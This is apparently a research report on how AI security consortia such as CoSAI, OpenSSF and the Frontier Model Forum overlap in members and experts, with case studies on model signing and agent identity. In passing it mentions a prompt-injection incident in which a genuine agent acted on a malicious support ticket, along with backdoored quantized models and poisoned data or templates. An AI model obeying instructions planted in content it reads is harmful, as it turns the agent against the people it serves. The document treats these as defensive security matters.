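Two fractions measure how far a pair of memberships overlap. The overlap coefficient divides the number of shared members by the size of the smaller body, and reaches 100% when all of the smaller body's members also belong to the larger one. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared members by the number of distinct members across both bodies, and reaches 100% only when the two lists are identical.

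CoSAI began in July 2024 with 14 companies. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Chainguard, Cisco, Cohere, GenLab, Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, PayPal and Wiz. The Frontier Model Forum had announced that May that Amazon and Meta were joining, which brought it to its present six members. All of the six except Meta were CoSAI founders, so the overlap coefficient is 5/6, or 83%. The two lists together contain 15 companies, so the Jaccard index is 5/15, or 33%.

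Meta has since joined CoSAI. OASIS's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026) is dated 3 February, but OASIS had already listed Meta as a sponsor a week earlier, when it announced the MCP guide. Every sponsor has a vote on CoSAI's board, so the board page also lists the sponsors. In late October 2026, that page, *Leadership Team*, listed 45 organisations, including all six members of the forum. By contrast, NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* listed 122 names that month, and only two of them, Amazon and Microsoft, belong to the forum.

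| Bodies compared | Members | Shared | Overlap coefficient | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI and Frontier Model Forum, July 2024 | 14 and 6 | 5 | 83% | 33% |
| CoSAI and Frontier Model Forum, October 2026 | 45 and 6 | 6 | 100% | 13% |
| Open Secure AI Alliance and Frontier Model Forum, October 2026 | 122 and 6 | 2 | 33% | 2% |
| Open Secure AI Alliance and CoSAI, October 2026 | 122 and 45 | 12 | 27% | 8% |

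Between 2024 and 2026 the overlap coefficient for CoSAI and the forum rose, while the Jaccard index fell by more than half. The coefficient rose because Meta joined CoSAI, which put every forum member inside it. The Jaccard index fell because CoSAI also took in dozens of other organisations, many of them small security companies and four of them universities. The overlap coefficient is more useful for judging whether the big labs are getting requests from both bodies. To test the suspicion that the two bodies are effectively the same group, the Jaccard index is better, and here it gives little support to that idea.

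The 100% figure is also less striking than it looks, because nearly any broad coalition on AI security would try to recruit the Frontier Model Forum's members, and there are only six, so each one moves the coefficient by 17 percentage points. The forum requires members to commit to at least three years of financial support, which may help explain why its list has barely changed while CoSAI's has tripled.

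Membership lists can also mislead. NVIDIA calls all 122 organisations "inaugural partners", though it also reported that Amazon joined eight days after the launch. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) listed the investment company BlackRock as a member in August, but BlackRock is not on the October list. Wiz, a founder of CoSAI, and Snyk and Zscaler, which were premier sponsors in February, no longer appear on CoSAI's board page. All three are in the Open Secure AI Alliance. The lists give no reasons for these changes, so although the companies appear to have moved from CoSAI to the alliance, they may have left CoSAI for an unrelated reason.

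Ownership also affects the overlap figures. Google is not in the alliance, but Wiz is, and Google agreed to buy Wiz in 2025. If Wiz counts as Google, the alliance has three of the forum's six members and the coefficient rises from 33% to 50%. The 12 organisations that CoSAI and the alliance share include both IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat. They also include Trend Micro, which the alliance lists as TrendAI, so a strict match of names would give 11.

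### The same company can send different people

A company with thousands of engineers can join five bodies and send different people to each. Amazon, Google and OpenAI, for example, have different people on the boards of CoSAI and the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body for open agent technology. The foundation's *Governing Board* includes David Nalley of Amazon, April Kyle Nassi of Google and Nick Cooper of OpenAI. CoSAI's board includes Matt Saner of Amazon, David LaBianca of Google and Nick Hamilton of OpenAI.

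Some companies also divide the work inside a single consortium. Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, sits on CoSAI's governing board, while CoSAI lists another Anthropic employee, Akila Srinivasan, as co-chair of the technical steering committee. IBM instead has one person, J.R. Rao, in both roles.

Comparing company lists can also miss people who work with several bodies. When CoSAI launched its workstream on agents, one of the two leads was Sarah Novotny, whom OASIS described as an independent consultant. If she also helped other bodies, a comparison of sponsors would not show it. Nor would it show overlap among engineers whose companies contribute to CoSAI without paying dues.

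Board membership is an imperfect guide to the expert pool. Hamilton runs governance, risk and compliance at OpenAI, and several other CoSAI board members manage large departments, so their colleagues may do the drafting. The same engineer could review documents for two bodies whose boards have no members in common. Chair lists, author lists and attendance records are therefore more useful.

### People with roles in several bodies

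The clearest overlap is between OpenSSF and CoSAI. Jay White of Microsoft and Mihai Maruseac of Google co-chair OpenSSF's working group on AI and machine learning. Both also take part in CoSAI's workstream on the AI supply chain, according to the group's strategy document, *MVSR Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) WG*. The document describes CoSAI as more focused on enterprise adoption and less confined to open source.

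In OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2024), a podcast recorded soon after CoSAI's launch, LaBianca said that the idea for the supply-chain workstream came out of conversations with White, Maruseac and others at Google. He called the groups' shared membership a "really wonderful overlap" and expected it to help them work together, though he acknowledged they might sometimes clash. Maruseac advised newcomers to start with any one of the forums and join the others as they have time.

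In the podcast, White also mentioned co-chairing OpenSSF's working group on diversity, and he sat on CoSAI's governing board at the time. He was on OASIS's Board of Directors in 2025, and OASIS has named him as co-chair of OSIM, its technical committee on supply-chain information. These roles bring his total to five positions besides his job at Microsoft, though he may not have held them all at once. By October 2026, Nicholas Butts held Microsoft's seat on CoSAI's board.

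Vincent Danen of Red Hat sits on the governing boards of both CoSAI and OpenSSF. Kayla Underkoffler, who represents Zenity at CoSAI, also contributes to OWASP's security baselines and has worked on updates to NIST standards. Omar Santos of Cisco co-chairs CoSAI's board, sits on the OASIS board, and leads or co-leads three other groups, which work on security advisories, product end-of-life information and incident response.

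Some of this overlap is weak evidence of a shortage of experts. Clinton, Daniel Rohrer of NVIDIA and Sarah Liang of EY, all on CoSAI's current board, were three of the nine OASIS directors on the 2025 list. But OASIS hosts CoSAI, and a company that pays for a project has an obvious reason to seek a seat on its host's board. Danen's board seats are better evidence of overlap between separate bodies, though they don't show that he reviews technical drafts for either.

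Rob van der Veer founded the OWASP AI Exchange and co-edits the security standard that will support the EU's AI Act, while also working as chief AI officer at the consultancy Software Improvement Group. He can take a definition that OWASP volunteers have agreed on into a formal standards committee without waiting for the two organisations to negotiate. But both projects depend on his time, and the same judgements may end up in both texts, so agreement between them may not be independent confirmation.

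The list of candidates to advise the planned Standards Authority, which includes Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, is weaker evidence of overlap because 李 described people under consideration, not appointments. The list shows whom the labs consider qualified, but not who will have time to advise.

Official biographies are also an unreliable way to find people with several roles. Of the 44 people named on CoSAI's board page, only Danen and Underkoffler mention current work with another of the main AI security consortia. Clinton, Rohrer and Liang leave out their OASIS directorships, so the number of people with outside roles is probably higher than the page suggests.

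### Authorship and attendance

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced OpenSSF's tool for checking that nobody has altered a model. One of its four authors is from Google, two are from NVIDIA and one is from the security company HiddenLayer. OpenSSF's strategy document places Maruseac in CoSAI's workstream but doesn't mention the other three. Only one of the four is therefore documented as working in both bodies, but a comparison by company would count three, because NVIDIA also belongs to CoSAI.

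Attendance records could settle such cases. OpenSSF's AI group meets every two weeks, and its *ai ml security* repository points to meeting notes for 2023, 2024 and 2025. The group's charter requires at least half of its collaborators (the contributors with the right to edit its work) to be present for a quorum, so someone has to know who is present when it votes. CoSAI keeps archived public mailing lists for all its workstreams, and their GitHub repositories show who proposed each change. The Frontier Model Forum is harder to study because its public description of its governance doesn't name its board members.

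These records have gaps. A name in the minutes may belong to someone who listened only briefly, and a reviewer who sends comments privately to an editor may not appear at all. OpenSSF warns that messages in its group's chat channel disappear over time. GitHub credits the person who uploads a change, who is sometimes an editor collecting suggestions from a meeting.

### What a proper network study would need

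A network study would link each person to every body where they have a role. Researchers should fix the list of bodies before looking up the members, so that they don't pick bodies already known to share people. They would also need a start and end date for every role. Otherwise White's seats in 2024 and Santos's in 2026 would appear to be held at the same time.

Matching names takes some care because one person can appear under different names, two people can share a name, and people can change employer between documents. White, for example, appears in OASIS records as Jautau "Jay" White and on GitHub under a username that does not contain his surname. The study should also count board seats, chair posts, attendance and authorship separately, because adding them together would make a director who attends four meetings a year look as busy as an engineer who edits a draft every week.

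A count of shared people can miss a bottleneck when two working groups depend heavily on the few members they share. Suppose each group has 30 active members and they share only their two chairs. The overlap coefficient is 2/30, or 7%, and the Jaccard index is 2/58, or about 3%. But if the chairs write most of the text, or are the only members who understand how to sign a very large model, both groups stall when the chairs are busy. A better test would be to remove the most connected people from the data and count how many workstreams lose their only lead, or how many drafts lose their only qualified reviewer.

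The study would also need a baseline for how often the same people would recur by chance. Large companies employ more security specialists, so some names would repeat even if each body recruited independently. To set the baseline, a researcher would have to estimate how many employees at each company could do the work. Companies rarely publish that number, and their own managers may disagree about it.

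The secretariats of closed bodies could compare their member lists privately and release only the number of matches. If they refuse, a researcher can still calculate a range for the overlap by assuming first that none of the hidden members appear elsewhere and then that all of them do. A smaller study doesn't need their permission, because OpenSSF's AI group and CoSAI's supply-chain workstream both leave public traces of who takes part. A researcher could compare a year of names from each to find out whether White and Maruseac are exceptions or whether much of the group attends both.

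## Why companies join several bodies and what it costs in expert time

Google and Microsoft each take part in ten of the 18 initiatives that Zenity counted, although most of these need time from similar kinds of engineers. Economists who study standards bodies say such groups multiply because backing another one can benefit a single company, even if the industry as a whole would do better with fewer.

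### Choosing between a friendly forum and a credible one

Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, consider a company, called the sponsor, that wants to promote an idea or technology. Users can't fully judge the idea, so the sponsor asks a body to endorse it. A tough body refuses more often than a friendly one, but its endorsement persuades more users. Forum shopping means choosing or founding the body most likely to give the result the sponsor wants.

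Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, restate the model with only a few symbols. A user who adopts the proposal gains a + b + c. The known strength of the proposal against its alternatives is a, and b is a part of its quality that nobody knows at the start. The sponsor's concessions to users, such as free licensing, are worth c and reduce its profit, P. The game has three steps:

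1. The sponsor chooses a body and a level of concessions.
2. The body studies the proposal, learns b, and endorses the proposal if a + b + c + αP is at least zero. The weight α is higher for bodies that care more about sponsors.
3. Users see the endorsement but not b. They adopt the proposal if the average gain from everything the body would have endorsed is at least zero.

Suppose b is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10, a is −2, and the sponsor concedes nothing. A body that endorses everything is useless to the sponsor, because users still expect to lose 2. A body that cares only about users endorses the proposal when b is at least 2, which happens 40% of the time. The sponsor does best with a body that refuses only when b is below −6. That body endorses the proposal 80% of the time, and b averages 2 when it does, which is just enough to persuade users.

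If the proposal is weaker, with a at −4, the sponsor needs a body that refuses anything with b below −2, and its chance of approval falls to 60%. A concession worth 1 to users raises that chance to 70%, and is worthwhile if it costs the sponsor less than a seventh of its profit. Sponsors of weaker proposals therefore need tougher bodies and concede more.

The basic model assumes that a body exists at every level of friendliness. Lerner and Tirole find that when there are fewer bodies to choose from, the sponsor has to concede more than it would like, which gives it a reason to found its own. They also find that regulating these choices would not improve outcomes for mildly attractive proposals. But the restated model leaves out the time experts spend on review, which is the most important burden when reviewers are scarce.

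Google's founding of CoSAI partly fits the model. When Google announced the coalition, it already had its own security framework and argued that putting any such framework into practice required a forum. A body under OASIS in which every sponsor has one vote is more credible than a group run by Google, and the equal votes are a kind of concession. The model fits less well in that CoSAI's working groups write documents themselves instead of judging a finished proposal, and Google gives up control rather than royalties.

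To test the model, Chiao and colleagues collected the rules of nearly 60 standards bodies in computing, telecommunications and electronics. Bodies that favoured sponsors demanded fewer concessions, and this link was stronger in fields with many competing bodies. Sponsor-friendly bodies were also more common in mature fields, where the researchers assumed proposals were stronger. The sample included only bodies that had survived, and the concessions concerned patents, which matter less for a free security guide. The results support the pattern the model predicts but don't explain why any particular company chose its forum.

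### Insurance, agendas and publicity

A company may also join a body because it fears what rivals will do there. *Value Propositions, Roles and Strategies*, a guide for prospective members on ConsortiumInfo.org, warns that a company that stays out may miss the chance to steer a standard towards its own products, or fail to stop a less compatible one from spreading. Members also often see drafts early, so they can adjust their products before outsiders can.

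This motive can lead companies to join a body that none of them wants. Suppose ten rivals each expect to spend 150 hours reworking their products if the others write a guide without them, while a seat takes 100 hours of an engineer's time. Each then saves 50 hours by joining. If the guide has no other value, the ten together lose 1,000 hours that they would have kept if the body had never opened, but none of them would gain by being the only one to leave.

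Founders get more than insurance because they choose the first agenda, and some expect to control a body's direction for years. 88open and SPARC International formed in the late 1980s, and PowerOpen in the early 1990s, all to challenge Microsoft's growing dominance in operating systems. Each promoted software for a different family of chips, so a merger would have required some backers to give up their own chips.

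Werle (2000), in *Institutional Aspects of Standardization*, describes this as a "battle of the sexes", a game in which everyone prefers a common solution to none but each side prefers its own. He notes that a single body looks most efficient for standards that make products work together, but the number of bodies grew quickly. The pressure to merge is probably weaker still in AI security, because a developer can ignore one of two guides to MCP, while two incompatible plugs cause trouble at once.

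Governments and companies also compete for leadership in AI rules. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) draws on an analysis of more than 500 AI standards and attributes their spread partly to this competition and partly to companies trying to prevent stricter regulation.

Some motives for joining don't involve rivalry. Blind and Mangelsdorf (2016), in *Motives to standardize*, identified five motives among German electrical engineering and machinery companies. Three were pursuing the company's own interests, influencing regulation and gaining market access. The other two were solving technical problems and seeking knowledge. An engineer who joins two groups to learn from both may be using the time well.

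Companies can buy publicity more easily than influence over a text. Anyone can do technical work at CoSAI for free, so its dues pay for votes and visibility. The visibility includes a logo on the website, help with a press announcement and the chance to have an executive quoted. OpenSSF lets premier members submit a blog post every quarter. Such publicity also attracts companies that want credit without changing anything, and this risk is greater when a body can't penalise its members.

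Most new members of the Agentic AI Foundation choose the cheaper tiers. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) lists three gold members, 33 silver members and 21 associates. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page gives the gold fee as $200,000 and silver fees as $5,000 to $75,000, while associates pay nothing. The eight platinum places, which cost existing Linux Foundation members $350,000 each and guarantee a board seat, are no longer on sale, so few of the new members can be paying to set the agenda.

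### Dues compared with staff time

Dues often cost a company less than its experts' time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts* page puts median US pay for these jobs at $129,180 a year in May 2025. If an analyst on that salary spends four hours of a 40-hour week on committee work, that time costs about $12,900 a year. An advertisement for a senior security engineer at Anthropic, reposted by the investor Index Ventures, offered between $320,000 and $405,000. A tenth of that is $32,000 to $40,500, more than the $31,500 that CoSAI charges a large general sponsor.

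Three such engineers would cost $96,000 to $121,500, at least three times the fee. Three analysts on the median salary would cost about $39,000, much closer to the dues. Neither figure includes benefits or the value of the work these employees would otherwise have done, which may be the largest cost if an engineer is the only one who understands a product. Membership is therefore much cheaper for a company that sends nobody than for one that does the work. According to the ConsortiumInfo.org guide, lending a valued engineer can burden a small company more than the dues do.

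### Whether experts are a common resource

Competition for expert time resembles the overuse of a shared resource such as a fishery. Each boat keeps its whole catch but bears only a small part of the harm from depleting the stock, so the fleet takes too much. Expert time is similar in one respect, because an hour spent on a CoSAI draft can't also go to OpenSSF.

The comparison doesn't hold for access, because employers control their engineers' time and pay their salaries. A company that thinks a fifth working group is pointless can refuse to send anyone. If every employer weighed all the benefits and drawbacks this way, experts' time would be limited but not overused, and companies would have chosen to use it elsewhere.

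But a company that founds a body doesn't have to supply the hours its rivals then spend guarding against it. Employers also give more weight to the benefit of their own seat than to the harm when their engineer's review arrives late at another body, since that harm falls on everyone who uses the document. Independent consultants and volunteers, such as some of those at OWASP, have no employer to refuse requests on their behalf, so the fishery comparison fits them better. Salaried experts' time is more like a crowded road. Each extra request delays the others but doesn't deplete the supply of experts, and the industry can train more.

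### Two illustrative calculations

Coordinating the bodies also takes time. If every body keeps a liaison (a person or agreement that carries information) with every other, k bodies need k(k−1)/2 links, one for each pair. The seven bodies that Zenity found working on agent security would need 21 links, and all 18 initiatives would need 153. If each link takes one person on each side an hour a month, seven bodies would need 42 hours a month and 18 would need 306.

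These are upper limits, since many pairs have little to discuss. A hub needs only one link per body, which means seven or 18 links in these cases. MOSAIC, the group in which several bodies compare their plans, could serve as such a hub. A hub avoids many meetings, but it can pass on only what its members share, and the few people who run it may become a bottleneck.

Suppose 40 experts can each give four hours a week to drafting and review, or 160 hours in total. Seven workstreams that each need 30 hours a week would require 210. With 50 hours too few, some documents would come out late, get thin reviews or have less qualified authors. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

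| Assumption changed | Hours available | Hours needed | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 210 | −50 |
| 53 experts instead of 40 | 212 | 210 | +2 |
| 5.5 hours per expert | 220 | 210 | +10 |
| Six workstreams | 160 | 180 | −20 |
| Five workstreams | 160 | 150 | +10 |
| 22 hours per workstream | 160 | 154 | +6 |
| Liaison between all seven (42 hours a month) | 160 | 220 | −60 |

The shortage would end if each expert gave an extra hour and a quarter a week, so an employer's decision about workloads could matter as much as a merger. A quarter of the tasks could also go to newcomers, and OpenSSF's premier members get 50 places on training courses. These figures are invented, and only surveys and workload records can show how large any real shortage is.

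One skill can also be in short supply even when the total is positive. Suppose only eight of the 40 experts understand how agents should hold and pass on credentials, and those eight have 32 hours between them. If two workstreams each need 20 hours from this group, the workstreams will be eight hours short, even if the other experts have time to spare.

### The case for overlap

A second group may find a mistake that the first missed. If each group overlooks a given flaw 30% of the time and they work independently, both miss it only 9% of the time. If the same specialist reviews both drafts, the chance that both miss it could stay near 30%. The benefit of a second review depends on the groups having different reviewers, which is difficult when there are few experts.

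People who belong to two groups can warn one that the other has already solved a problem, or that two drafts use the same word differently. But they also make the groups less independent, because they can pass on errors as well as good ideas. Having one or two shared members and otherwise separate reviewers would probably keep most of the benefits of both coordination and independence.

Having several bodies also limits the power of any one company. If one firm dominates the only forum, its rivals must accept its terms or work alone, but they can leave if there is a second forum. The dominant firm can also move to whichever body is friendlier to it. In Lerner and Tirole's model, users take this into account because they know how friendly each body is, but a buyer comparing two new AI coalitions may not know this.

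Small groups can also move faster. Chiao and colleagues describe invitation-only groups that reach agreement quickly, while approval from slower, more open bodies is often more convincing. If attackers are already exploiting a weakness, a quick guide followed by a formal standard could be worth two rounds of work.

An additional consortium can save expert time. *Who Cooperates in Standards Consortia* (Baron and Pohlmann, 2013) used patents to compare companies' research and found that members of the same consortium tended to work on rival solutions. One explanation it offers is that the companies want to avoid duplicate research and settle disputes before they reach a larger standards body. The evidence comes from technologies with many patents, so it may not apply to security guidance.

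### Predictions that evidence could test

Several of these explanations may be true at once, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forum shopping | Companies take weaker proposals to stricter bodies and give up more control there | Companies use the same body whatever the proposal |
| Insurance | Companies join soon after a rival and mostly observe | Most new members start drafting |
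| Agenda-setting | First documents follow the founders' own frameworks | Other members change the founders' plans early on |
| Publicity | Many paying members contribute no work | Contributions rise with dues |
| Overused experts | Adding a workstream delays others with the same reviewers | New groups bring in new reviewers and others stay on time |
| Useful overlap | One group corrects an error after another finds it | Both groups repeat the same errors |

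Brian Gracely of Red Hat welcomes competition among the alliances and expects consolidation, as some groups join forces and others find they are too small (Willing, 2026, *AI Cybersecurity Needs Collective Defense, But Multiplying Alliances Risk Confusing Enterprise Buyers*). Consolidation should happen if companies leave bodies that aren't worth their engineers' time. But if they stay mainly to watch their rivals, most of the bodies could survive long after their members have stopped finding them useful.

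## Case histories of overlap in model signing and agent security

When two bodies work on the same problem, their finished documents can help show whether the second built on the first's work or started again. Several consortia have worked on both model signing and agent identity. OpenSSF wrote a signing format and CoSAI recommended it, but at least five bodies have produced or started their own guidance on agent identity, with much less sign of reuse.

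### How a signature protects a model

A model usually comes as a folder of files, including the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces the model can process. A signature lets anyone who downloads the folder check that it is the one the publisher signed. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes the process, which has four steps:

1. The publisher runs each file through a hash function, which turns it into a short number. Changing a single byte gives a different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one.
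2. The publisher lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key.
3. The user checks the signature with the matching public key, which confirms that nobody has altered the manifest.
4. The user recalculates the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. A single mismatch makes the check fail.

If an attacker changes the weights, the hash of the weights no longer matches the manifest, and if the attacker edits the manifest too, the signature check fails. The attacker could still sign a new manifest with a different key, so users also have to specify whose signature they expect. IBM's instructions for its Granite models, for example, include the IBM identity that users should check for.

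Anyone who steals a private key can use it to sign malicious models. Sigstore, a set of free signing tools, reduces this risk by replacing permanent keys with short-lived certificates. The publisher logs in, receives a certificate and signs the model, and Sigstore records the event in a public log. Google recommends this method partly because anyone can search the log for signatures on malicious files. OpenSSF says companies that already manage their own keys or certificates can use those instead.

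Because models are so large, OpenSSF's software can hash many files at once, and users who need only one version of the weights can check that version alone.

A model can have a valid signature and still be unsafe. A developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned data can sign the result, and every later signature check will pass. An insider could also alter the model between training and signing. CoSAI therefore advises developers to sign as soon as possible after training, and again when they publish.

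### From OpenSSF's format to CoSAI's paper

OpenSSF set up a special interest group to write a signing specification that could handle very large models and many file formats. After about a year of work, Maruseac and colleagues announced version 1.0 of the software on 4 April 2025. It includes a command-line tool and a library that other programs can use. The format is called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS.

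The people involved had already planned to continue at CoSAI. Google said in its post about the release that it and several partners were starting a CoSAI group on the future of signing. The group would extend tamper-proof records to other facts about a model, such as its evaluation results. Maruseac and colleagues also wrote that the extension to other metadata had been proposed under CoSAI.

CoSAI's board approved the resulting paper on 29 September 2025. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced it on 18 November. The paper compares OMS with several older formats and recommends OMS, rejecting some alternatives as too complex and others as too slow for large models. It also covers when to sign, who should check signatures, and how a company can start with simple integrity checks before recording which models and data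 a new model came from. CoSAI (2025) summarised the advice for executives in a separate article.

OpenSSF and CoSAI mostly divided the work between them. If CoSAI had written a format to rival OpenSSF's, model hubs would have had to choose one or support both. CoSAI's paper repeats some of OpenSSF's explanation of hashes and manifests, but a company deciding how to deploy models needs that explanation, and the paper's advice on checking and company policy goes well beyond OpenSSF's announcement.

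The credits suggest that the handover went smoothly because at least four of the paper's 16 leads, editors and contributors worked on both sides. Mihai Maruseac of Google, Martin Sablotny of NVIDIA and Eoin Wickens of HiddenLayer had been among the four people who wrote OpenSSF's launch announcement. Jay White of Microsoft, one of the paper's leads, chairs OpenSSF's AI group with Maruseac. OpenSSF's strategy document mentions only the two co-chairs as overlapping. The paper's other contributors included three people from Thomson Reuters, which mainly needs to check models made by others. Nobody from a company of that kind helped write OpenSSF's announcement.

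The shared authorship also makes CoSAI's endorsement less independent. Maruseac chairs the OpenSSF project and was an editor of the paper that recommended the project's format, OMS. The paper's only adoption case is NVIDIA, whose employees help lead the project. The paper still compares OMS with other formats and gives reasons that outsiders can check.

CoSAI's paper also doesn't replace SLSA, OpenSSF's scheme for recording how software was built. SLSA records can refer to the whole model by a single hash computed from the manifest.

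Duplication is more likely in the next stage, provenance, which is the record of where a model came from and how its developers made it. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Celebrates New Members, No-Cost Tooling, and Project Milestones* announced new OpenSSF groups on model provenance and on using graphics processors to check model integrity. CoSAI is preparing a maturity model for the integrity and provenance of AI files. OpenSSF and CoSAI could divide this work as they divided signing, but neither has published an agreement to do so.

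### Who signs models and who checks them

NVIDIA has gone furthest among the vendors. It has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, a month before OpenSSF declared the signing software stable. NVIDIA's serving software automatically checks downloaded files against checksums, but users must install and run a separate tool to verify the signature, according to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*. A checksum is an unsigned hash, so it can detect a damaged download but offers little protection against an attacker who can replace both the file and the checksum.

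IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change. Google worked with Kaggle, its model hub, on signing models as people upload them. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that the partners "integrated" OMS into Kaggle but also calls the work an experiment and a prototype, so it is weak evidence that signing is routine there.

Hugging Face matters more for overall adoption because of its size. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted about 1.92 million models on it. OpenSSF's library was designed to connect to such hubs, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, but the website of *modelvet*, a free tool for vetting downloads, describes signing as "essentially unadopted on Hugging Face". That is one developer's impression, and the developer gives no count, but I found nothing in the vendors' announcements that contradicts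 it.

Signing also does little good until the software that loads models checks signatures by default. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that checking was still manual for most downloaded models. Red Hat ships a checker that operators can attach to their model servers. Kliukovkin has proposed building one into KServe, a widely used program for running models, and KServe's developers were still reviewing the design in July 2026. Checking need not slow delivery much if the model is hashed during the download, which added less than 0.1% to the delivery time in Kliukovkin's tests. Hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%.

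| Organisation | Signing | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA (NGC catalogue) | All its own models since March 2025 | Automatic checksums; users verify signatures themselves |
| IBM (Granite models) | Yes, as an experimental feature | Users run a command |
| Google (Kaggle) | Prototype at upload | Prototype displays a "signed" status |
| Hugging Face | Apparently rare | Users need separate tools |
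| Red Hat | – | Ships a checker for model servers |
| KServe | – | Proposed |

Many people also run a different file from the one the developer signed. They download a quantized copy, which stores the weights with less precision so that the model fits on a smaller computer, and which is usually made by someone other than the developer. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of such copies on Hugging Face. None recorded enough about how the copies were made for an outsider to rebuild them exactly and compare the results.

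The maker of a quantized copy could sign it, but the signature would show only who published the copy, not whether they had put a backdoor in it. Rebuilding the copy from the signed original is a stronger test, and Liu and Tsai showed that it can work. When they supplied two missing settings for four collections, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. Better records of such settings would therefore solve much of the problem.

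CoSAI's paper already recommends that developers sign a model again after quantizing it, and that they sign all of its files together. Practice lags on both points. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and settings that publishers often leave unsigned, and notes that signing the whole package would prevent it. There are too few people to build signing and checking into the software that others use, and another guide would add little. OpenSSF still listed the signing project in its "Sandbox" stage in June 2026, while Sigstore and SLSA had graduated.

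### How an agent proves its identity and receives permissions

NVIDIA now also uses OMS to sign agent skills, according to its *Verify Signed Agent Skills*. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. The signature shows that nobody has changed the folder since NVIDIA signed it, but a service that the agent contacts still has to check which agent is calling, for whom, and what it may do.

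CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) gives the coalition's fullest answer. Its main example is an agent that processes invoices. The company registers the agent and gives the running copy its own identity. When a clerk starts a session, the agent receives a token, a short-lived digital pass that names both the clerk and the agent. The token lets the agent view invoices and propose payments for certain cost centres.

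The payment service then applies its own rule. In CoSAI's sample, the agent can make a payment of up to 5,000 to an approved supplier if the clerk has the right role and the risk score is below 70. If the agent passes work to another agent, it can't pass on more permissions than the clerk had. The logs record both names at every step, so an investigator can find out who authorised a bad payment.

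Narrower permissions would have limited the damage from the Supabase attack, but proof of identity would not have stopped it, because the agent that read the malicious support ticket was genuine.

CoSAI's earlier guide to MCP divides the same subject into two categories of threat, weak authentication and weak access control. Other bodies have addressed it with different kinds of products.

| Body | Product | What it offers on identity and permissions |
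|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | MCP guide and identity paper | Threats, controls and a worked design |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Identity paper | A new approach to managing agents' access |
| OWASP | Top ten lists | Ranked risks, including identity and privilege abuse |
| OpenSSF | SAFE-MCP | A catalogue of attack techniques and defences |
| NIST | Agent Standards Initiative | Research and consultation on agent identity |
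| Agentic AI Foundation | MCP specification | Rules that connected software must follow |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Shared AI Findings Exchange | Lessons from incidents, but no identity rules so far |

OWASP alone gives developers three lists to consult on agent security. Its top ten for agentic applications includes identity and privilege abuse. Resilient Cyber's *Identity Is the Agentic AI Problem* describes OWASP's 2025 list for non-human identities, which covers problems such as leaked secrets and credentials that stay valid too long. According to Truth Vouch (2026), a software vendor, OWASP added a list for MCP in February 2026, a few weeks after CoSAI published its guide.

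In the spring of 2026, NIST was still collecting opinions, while CoSAI already had a design. *Who Is That Agent?* (2026) describes a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, with comments due by 2 April, and meetings with the health, finance and education sectors. NIST's eventual advice could influence buyers more than any of the industry guides.

The Agentic AI Foundation influences software more directly because it hosts MCP itself. Developers can ignore a white paper, but if their program doesn't follow the MCP specification, it may fail to connect or may not meet the specification's security requirements.

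### Agreement, conflict and shared names

The bodies agree most clearly on tokens. MCP's specification forbids servers from accepting tokens issued for a different service, and *MCP Security Best Practices 2025* restates the rule. Without it, an attacker who obtained a token for a harmless service might be able to use it on a sensitive one. CoSAI tells gateways never to forward the original token, and *MCP Security Controls 2025* puts the same problem under the first entry in OWASP's MCP list. A developer who followed any of the three would fix the same weakness.

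The two groups disagree more about how much has to change. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Identity and Access Management* (August 2025) came out seven months before CoSAI's paper, which has nearly the same title. The Alliance's paper presents a "new approach" because existing protocols "can't keep up" with agents. CoSAI also finds the existing systems inadequate, but it wants companies to extend them and warns against building a separate system for agents. A company's spending would be quite different depending on which advice it followed.

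This pair is also the best evidence of poor coordination. CoSAI's reference list includes technical standards, official guidance, the EU's AI Act and its own MCP guide, but not the Cloud Security Alliance's paper. The writers may have read it anyway. Resilient Cyber considers CoSAI's paper one of the more comprehensive attempts at the problem, so the second effort was not necessarily wasted. But readers have to work out for themselves where the two papers differ, which a one-page comparison could have explained.

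The word "identity" is ambiguous even within CoSAI's paper. The opening summary recommends a short-lived identity for each agent, while a later section recommends one that persists for the agent's whole life. The two recommendations are compatible if the persistent identity belongs to the registered agent and the short-lived one to a running copy. In an emergency, cancelling an "identity" could stop one copy or all of them, depending on which is meant.

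"Agent card" also has two meanings. CoSAI uses it for a record of an agent's code, settings and policy, and the running copy gets its identity from that record. In Agent2Agent, a protocol Google created for communication between agents, an agent card is a public description of what an agent can do and how to reach it.

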